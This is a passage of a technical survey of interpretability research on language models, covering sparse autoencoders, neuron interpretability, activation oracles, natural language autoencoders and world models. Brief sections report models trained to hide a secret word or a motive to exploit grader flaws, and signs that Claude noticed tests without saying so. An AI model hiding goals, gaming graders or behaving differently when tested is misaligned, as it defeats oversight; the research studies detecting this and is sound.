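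A feature that responds to a name in several languages and to a photo cannot depend on one particular sequence of tokens. This supports the claim that regularities come from many examples together, and is evidence against describing them purely as links between words. The experiment with the feature's strength also showed that its direction affects what the model writes. The researchers chose the size of the dictionary, so its 34 million entries are not evidence that Claude has 34 million features.

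### Split features and missing features

Larger dictionaries often split a feature into several narrower ones. An entry for cars in a small dictionary may become separate entries for sports cars, taxis and car repairs in a larger one. It isn't obvious how large a dictionary should be.

A related problem, called absorption, comes from the penalty on strength. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), so a text about a dog has the activation (1, 1). Two separate entries would reproduce it with a total strength of 2. A single entry that points halfway between them needs a strength of only 1.41, so training may produce that entry instead. The "animal" entry is then active for cats and horses but not for dogs, so using it to detect animals would miss dogs. Shi and colleagues report on a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries in seven designs. Increasing the number of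 entries from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved the reconstruction in every design but made absorption worse in six of them.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues summarize, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of dictionary accounted for about two thirds of the variation but contained a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some features were much more frequent than others, the dictionaries contained close matches for between 7% and 9% of the directions. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions in the first test.

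Training a dictionary to reconstruct activations also favors entries for any direction along which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses it. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, one such dictionary assigned 593 entries to a direction that had no measurable effect after the first token, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output assigned it two.

Dictionaries for language models also leave out a lot, as those for image models did. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

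### Comparisons with probes and random networks

Board games provide a good test because the correct features are known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), as Shi and colleagues recount, used a transformer trained on records of chess games. They measured how well single dictionary entries identified properties of the board, and how well groups of reliable entries reproduced the board:

| Method | Single properties | Whole board |
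|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries clearly found something the model had learned, but they recovered less of it than probes did. The probes had the advantage of a known target, but people who want to detect something usually know what it is. In other studies that Shi and colleagues review, dictionaries performed worse on average than ordinary linear classifiers, even when training examples were scarce or partly mislabeled. For steering, they were also not competitive with simpler methods.

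Some standard scores barely depend on what the dictionary has learned. Korznikov and colleagues gave part of a sparse autoencoder random values that training could not change, or could change only slightly. In a common test, a language model describes each dictionary entry in words, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the entry is active. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. Training a dictionary is still useful, because random directions did much worse in a harder test that required precise control over the model's answers.

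A similar problem arises when the language model is random. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that sparse autoencoders, probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have never been trained. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. One possible reason untrained networks yield plausible explanations is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. So the fact that people can easily label a feature is not by itself evidence that training produced it. The chess results show that comparison with a random network can help determine whether it did.

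### The case for studying neurons directly

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, which made them hard to interpret. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features to represent than neurons combines unrelated features in one neuron, as long as they rarely occur together.

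In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped discover some of it and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Cammarata offers the argument as a working hypothesis and starts with InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied the problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not combine unrelated things.

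The original example of superposition was a car feature that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. According to Cammarata, no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, so they do not store it. Many other mixtures arose when neurons gradually began responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

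The retrained network is good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not force a network to mix unrelated things. It is weaker evidence about the original network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that dictionaries separate some of the original network's mixed neurons into clearer parts, but this doesn't show whether the parts were unrelated.

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the essay counts each sign, or "pole", separately. It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related ones, and that about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

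### How few neurons a model needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire and including Cammarata, followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has experts in its feed-forward layers. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

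Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. From the description alone, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, in which a neuron for Colorado, for example, should rarely be active. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was switched off, this simulation repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible simulation could. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but the researchers acknowledge that some have unrelated roles.

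A neuron can be rarely active and still serve several unrelated functions, so the 92.2% result does not show that neurons are easy to interpret. Superposition even requires features to be rarely active. The 2.9% rise may also be more harmful than it sounds, since Bushnaq's estimate shows that a small increase in error can correspond to a large difference in training.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models with publicly available weights. The post objects partly to how Tigges and colleagues counted neurons. They left untouched Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Counting its neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same error to 12%.

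Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction may involve a great many neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), asks which texts the results are based on. It proposes tests with nonsense, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. People most need explanations for unusual inputs like these, and neurons may behave differently on them.

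### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at neurons' outputs instead. Because it comes from Anthropic, it is a useful check on Goodfire's conclusions. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of the token "John", as in John the Ripper and John the apostle. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention "John".

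Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also interpreted the vectors with the J-lens, which scores words, so they may have missed concepts that no single word expresses.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested practical uses of individual neurons. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than keyword searches.

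The "John" neuron has two functions if one counts the kinds of input it responds to, but only one if one counts what it adds. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures depends on choices like this, and on how many weak activations to include. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share closer to 97%, though from small samples, and warns against relying on a single score. People also often see patterns where there may be none. Shi and colleagues note that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent themes about as often in the texts that most strongly activated random directions as in those that most strongly activated neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labeling study to test the 90% figure.

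### Superposition without tangled neurons

Superposition and neurons that respond to more than one feature can each occur without the other. In a layer with two neurons, two features might have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and now both neurons respond to both features. There is still no superposition, because the directions are still perpendicular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can respond to several features without superposition.

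Conversely, neurons that are easy to interpret can write to a residual stream full of overlapping features. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, but its residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions. If one neuron in a hundred added a concept of its own, there would be about 13,000 such concepts, and their vectors would have to overlap. The model could avoid this by using the same direction for different concepts in different layers, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The evidence that neurons are easy to interpret is therefore compatible with superposition in the residual stream, and may even strengthen the case for it.

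Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream has a greater need for compression, and superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. The model would probably lose more by correcting the resulting errors than it gained from the added superposition.

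Experiments with small networks suggest that whether neurons share work depends on the training task. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs. When it was trained to reduce squared error, as is usual, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When training penalized large errors more heavily, the network spread each input over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. So having fewer neurons than inputs is not enough to make neurons share work.

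Overlap in the residual stream can still make a network with clear neurons hard to understand. Suppose one neuron adds the vector (1, 0) for "Colorado" and a neuron in a later layer reads the direction (0.3, 0.95) for "jazz". Their dot product is 0.3, so someone looking only at the weights would see a connection between the two, even if it plays no useful role in the model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such accidental connections interference weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they trained a single-layer model to study how these weights affect its predictions.

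Restricting a model's connections during training leaves fewer to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The parts of the model responsible for simple tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with straightforward links between them. Setting more weights to zero made the model less capable, although larger models improved the trade-off.

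## Translating vectors into sentences

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of dictionary entries, and someone still has to work out what each entry means. Other methods turn the activation directly into words. Their most interesting results are words for things the model's input never mentions, because that information must come from somewhere other than the text.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

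The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest method, the logit lens, in 2020. ("Logits" are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.) It applies the unembedding to an activation from a middle layer, as though the model had no further layers. The earlier example about the capital of France used this method to show that Lyon still scored higher than Paris before the last attention step.

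The unembedding suits the last layer, but earlier layers may encode the same word in a different direction. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix that approximates what the later layers do. To build this matrix, researchers calculate how a small change in the middle activation would change later ones at many positions in a text, then average the results. Some positions give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version better revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

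Each of these lenses produces a list of single tokens with scores. If "Russian" scores highly, the list doesn't show whether the text is about Russia, is written in Russian or has a Russian author.

### Asking a second model

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation *v* to the running vector *h* at the placeholder, scaled to the same length as *h*:

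new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If *h* is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and *v* is (0, 2), the program adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9).

The oracles trained on about a million examples. In one task, the questions were about the instructions a chatbot had received, and in another, they were yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. This third task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

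One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from these versions. It named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for a logit lens method, the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The gain was smaller in a test where a model secretly followed a coded instruction (59% compared with 52%).

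Leaving the word out of the prompt is important because an oracle is a capable language model and can often guess the answer from the text's topic. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that, for some tasks used to test such methods, descriptions of activations add no information beyond the input text.

The question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles at Anthropic and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained these oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made the problem worse. The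 paper's main method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no question.

### From vector to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. It contains just the layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a learned matrix and constant turn its last activation into the estimate. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and R(z) the reconstruction, then

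loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to a length of 1 and report the result as a share of the variance:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.44) for the first and (0.44, 0.9) for the second, each squared error is about 0.2, so the reconstructor explains about 60% of the variance.

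The reconstructor learns by backpropagation, like the models in earlier sections. The verbalizer cannot learn this way because its output is a series of words, and a word cannot change by a small amount. It is trained with reinforcement learning instead. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction errors more likely.

The loss does not require descriptions to be readable. Verbalizers that started as plain copies wrote nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the truncated text. The verbalizer then learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce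 the activation from the summary. After this step alone, the reconstructions usually explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Training the two together raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models.

The two networks could still have developed a private code that hides information in ordinary-looking phrases. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

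### From rabbit to mouse

Earlier work had found that Claude chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break, before the second line began, already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

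Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels much of the error they share. The program scaled the difference, Δ, to a chosen fraction of the activation's length and added it at the line break.

When that fraction was at least half, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The plan may be spread over other layers and positions, or the reconstruction may have missed part of it.

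The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit did not involve any number, so it probably changed what the model represented about the reward. But the setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behavior in the public version of the model.

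### English prompts, Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the reply was in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt's first plausible cue, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever any other foreign language.

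This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. A model could predict such replies better by guessing the writer's first language from small clues. They searched the data and found examples like this. This does not prove that the examples caused the behavior, but the descriptions had led to a specific, correct prediction. An oracle might have confirmed the suspicion, but only if someone had thought to ask whether the user seemed Russian.

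The model had apparently learned a real but unintended regularity in its training data, about something the prompts did not state.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested more systematically whether descriptions reveal such unstated properties. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of blog authors, the period in which books were written and the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The model saw either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from random points in the text. For almost every wording of the questions, it was more accurate with the descriptions. This is evidence that models encode more than surface associations, although age, period and native language also affect a writer's choice of words. The stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the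 text alone.

The verbalizer may also add information that was not in the activation. In one test, AI agents investigated a Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide this. Agents given the verbalizer's descriptions discovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without them did so in less than 3%, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws, although the prompt did not mention it. But the verbalizer was a copy of the same model and had learned about the study too, so the name could have come from its weights instead of the activation.

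### Right theme, wrong details

One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. A description of a passage about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were true more often than specific details, and that most false statements were at least related to the text.

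The loss helps explain this. Similar things have similar vectors, so naming the wrong Korean king may still bring the reconstruction close to the original. When the researchers deleted single statements from descriptions, deleting true ones hurt reconstruction most on average, followed by false but related ones, then unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users nevertheless rely mainly on the reconstruction score. Repetition is a better guide, because statements that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens are more likely to be true.

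The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced it by adding a short final stage in which another language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones. When they used this reward from the start, the descriptions became vague. A better reconstruction score also did not always mean a more useful description. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps, but the descriptions later revealed less about when a book was written or how the model had solved a math problem, even as reconstruction kept improving.

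Researchers can check these statements against the text, but they cannot check statements about the model itself this way. In safety tests, some descriptions suggested that Claude had recognized the situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check this indirectly. Such descriptions generally became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and more common when they steered the model toward the idea of being tested. Predicting what a model would do in a different situation is even harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

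### What the words leave out

Even the best of the three Claude autoencoders left about a fifth of the variance unexplained. As with sparse autoencoders, this figure does not measure how much the unexplained part affects the model's output.

The warm start also influences what the descriptions mention. Claude wrote the summaries used for it, and was told to list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. The descriptions kept the style of these summaries throughout training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. So when a description mentions an expected rhyme or an unfinished quotation, it follows a format that the verbalizer learned from another model's guesses.

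Some information may be impossible to put into words. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model could use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Their argument is mathematical: all finite descriptions would fit in one endless list, but there are too many ways to divide a continuous space into regions for any list to hold. Some possible distinctions therefore have no description, though the paper treats whether any trained model uses one as an empirical question. It also separates missing concepts from missing words. Russian has two basic words for light and dark blue where English has one, yet English speakers can easily understand the difference. Even if people had no concept for a distinction, researchers could still find it, measure when it is active and change it to see what happens, as they do with other features.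 A natural language autoencoder might miss it, or describe it with the nearest familiar idea.

A description also doesn't show how the model computed the activation. It might include the fact that a line of text has room for eight more characters, but not the rotating curves that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to calculate this.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes the Anthropic interpretability team's move away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, toward research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult,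 but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in the monitors it runs on its models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

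## Procedures and models of a situation beyond word association

The claim that generative models hold only surface associations is about how they produce their output, so researchers can test it only by finding out what the models compute along the way. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, describe two possibilities. A network might memorize "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process that produces the text, or it might build a model of that process. Board games are a convenient test because researchers know the process exactly.

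### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black and which are white.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or A4, and the network had to predict the next one. It received no board, colors or rules. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. That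 network's first choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

Linear probes correctly classified a square as black, white or empty only 62% to 75% of the time, although more complex probes reached 98%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reached 99% with linear probes by relabeling the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. These labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players, and the labels let the same rule work for either one.

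The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. For example, let *m* be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black if (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white if it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each color occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. An activation that contains *m* and *t* therefore determines the color, but a linear probe cannot read the color from those two values.

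Both teams also changed the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output for one square changed to a different color. They then counted the illegal moves that the network's top predictions included and the legal moves they missed, based on the changed board. The network made 0.12 errors per position with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors compared with 2.59), which the training games cannot have contained. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

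So this network does more than record which moves tend to follow each other. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test on seven kinds of language model, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and also found evidence that they represent the board internally.

However, the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. As the board fills up, it is more likely that all the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough near the end. A network can also encode a readable board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a single-layer network that made legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board from its activations, but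 changing the board did not have the expected effect on the moves. A four-layer network did use its board.

### Adding by rotation or by rules of thumb

Addition is a better test of procedures, because a model could learn sums one at a time, apply a general method or do something in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models add by rotation. In three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, they found that the activation at a number *a* is close to

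h(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* turns these nine numbers into a full activation. With a single period, the points would form a helix, which goes around in a circle while it moves steadily in one direction.

In the sum 36 + 59, each unit is 36 degrees on the circle with period 10, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324, ignoring full turns. These angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4. They add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighboring answers are close together on this circle, and the circles with shorter periods help tell them apart.

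To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted an activation for the right one. The complete activation raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.3. An activation calculated from the nine numbers of the helix raised it by 7.2, while one calculated from nine powers of *a* raised it by only 3.1. When GPT-J adds, attention copies the helices for both numbers to the last position, where feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer.

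They could not isolate how those layers combine the two helices. They suspect the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but caution that rotation may be only one of several methods. The helix of the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* after studying individual neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to do arithmetic, and that most of these followed simple rules of thumb. For 226 − 68, one neuron raised the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. If a second neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8 and a third raised those of answers between 155 and 165, only the correct answer, 158, would be raised by all three.

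Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant rules together gave the correct answer too little support, even though there were enough of them. The researchers conclude that models neither memorize sums nor use a proper algorithm. However, they chose the types of rules themselves, and a neuron could count as following a rule with only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated it and the problems where the rule applied, so the classification could hide a more regular structure.

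The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb and also detects one angle on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rose and fell in waves with the same periods as the helix. Researchers still disagree about whether the rules add up to a general method. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same few neurons for months, hours and plain numbers, which suggests that they do, at least in that model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a shared mechanism gives people a reason to trust the model on new problems, as long as the mechanism keeps controlling the answers.

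*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that its tests cannot rule out exact calculation alongside rules of thumb in the same model.

### Intermediate steps in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, most of which are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they could then follow how one feature activates another until the model produces a word. Because the imitation is imperfect, they checked their conclusions by changing the same features in the original model.

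Researchers found that Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in many texts that contain no addition problem. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the volume's year, 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is hard to explain as an association between particular words, because the same feature contributes to the answer in both an arithmetic problem and a list of references.

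Another prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" because Dallas and Austin often occur together, or it could first identify the state. The researchers traced both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, even though an association also contributed.

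Claude also plans some rhymes in advance. In a couplet about a carrot, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" at that point changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. In a poem about gray clouds, it wrote, "And all the world is wet and green." Making the same kind of change at other positions in the carrot poem had no such effect.

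Next-word prediction can therefore involve preparing for a word several steps ahead. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so this may not always happen, although their tools may have missed such features in the other poems.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even in those cases it captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why the model attends to one word instead of another. In one example about antonyms, an important step seemed to depend on which word the model attended to.

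### Which animal does the chasing

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so adding up the word vectors gives the same result for both. To represent the difference, a model has to bind each word to its part in the sentence, as an image model has to bind each color to the right object. In a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, the words are "fillers" and the parts they play are "roles". Multiplying every entry of a filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector gives a table, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence.

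Suppose that "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), while the role of subject is (1, 1) and that of object is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the tables are:

| Sentence | Table for the subject | Table for the object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The sums differ, and the words can be recovered from them using the role vectors. For the subject of the first sentence, the dot products of the rows with (1, 1) are 2 and 4. Dividing both by 2 gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats".

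*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests whether language models arrive at something similar without anyone designing them to. The researchers looked for filler vectors *f*, role vectors *r*, a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b* that made

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

as close as possible to the model's activations, where ⊗ stands for the multiplication into a table. They then ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the results of this formula in place of its own activations for the varying part of the input, at every layer. The six tasks included arithmetic, logic puzzles, predicting what a piece of code does and turning sentences into the passive. With the best set of roles, accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own. A version of the formula that ignored word order did worse on all six tasks.

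The formula also let the researchers edit one part of a sentence. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as though the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, the output changed as intended 90% of the time on average.

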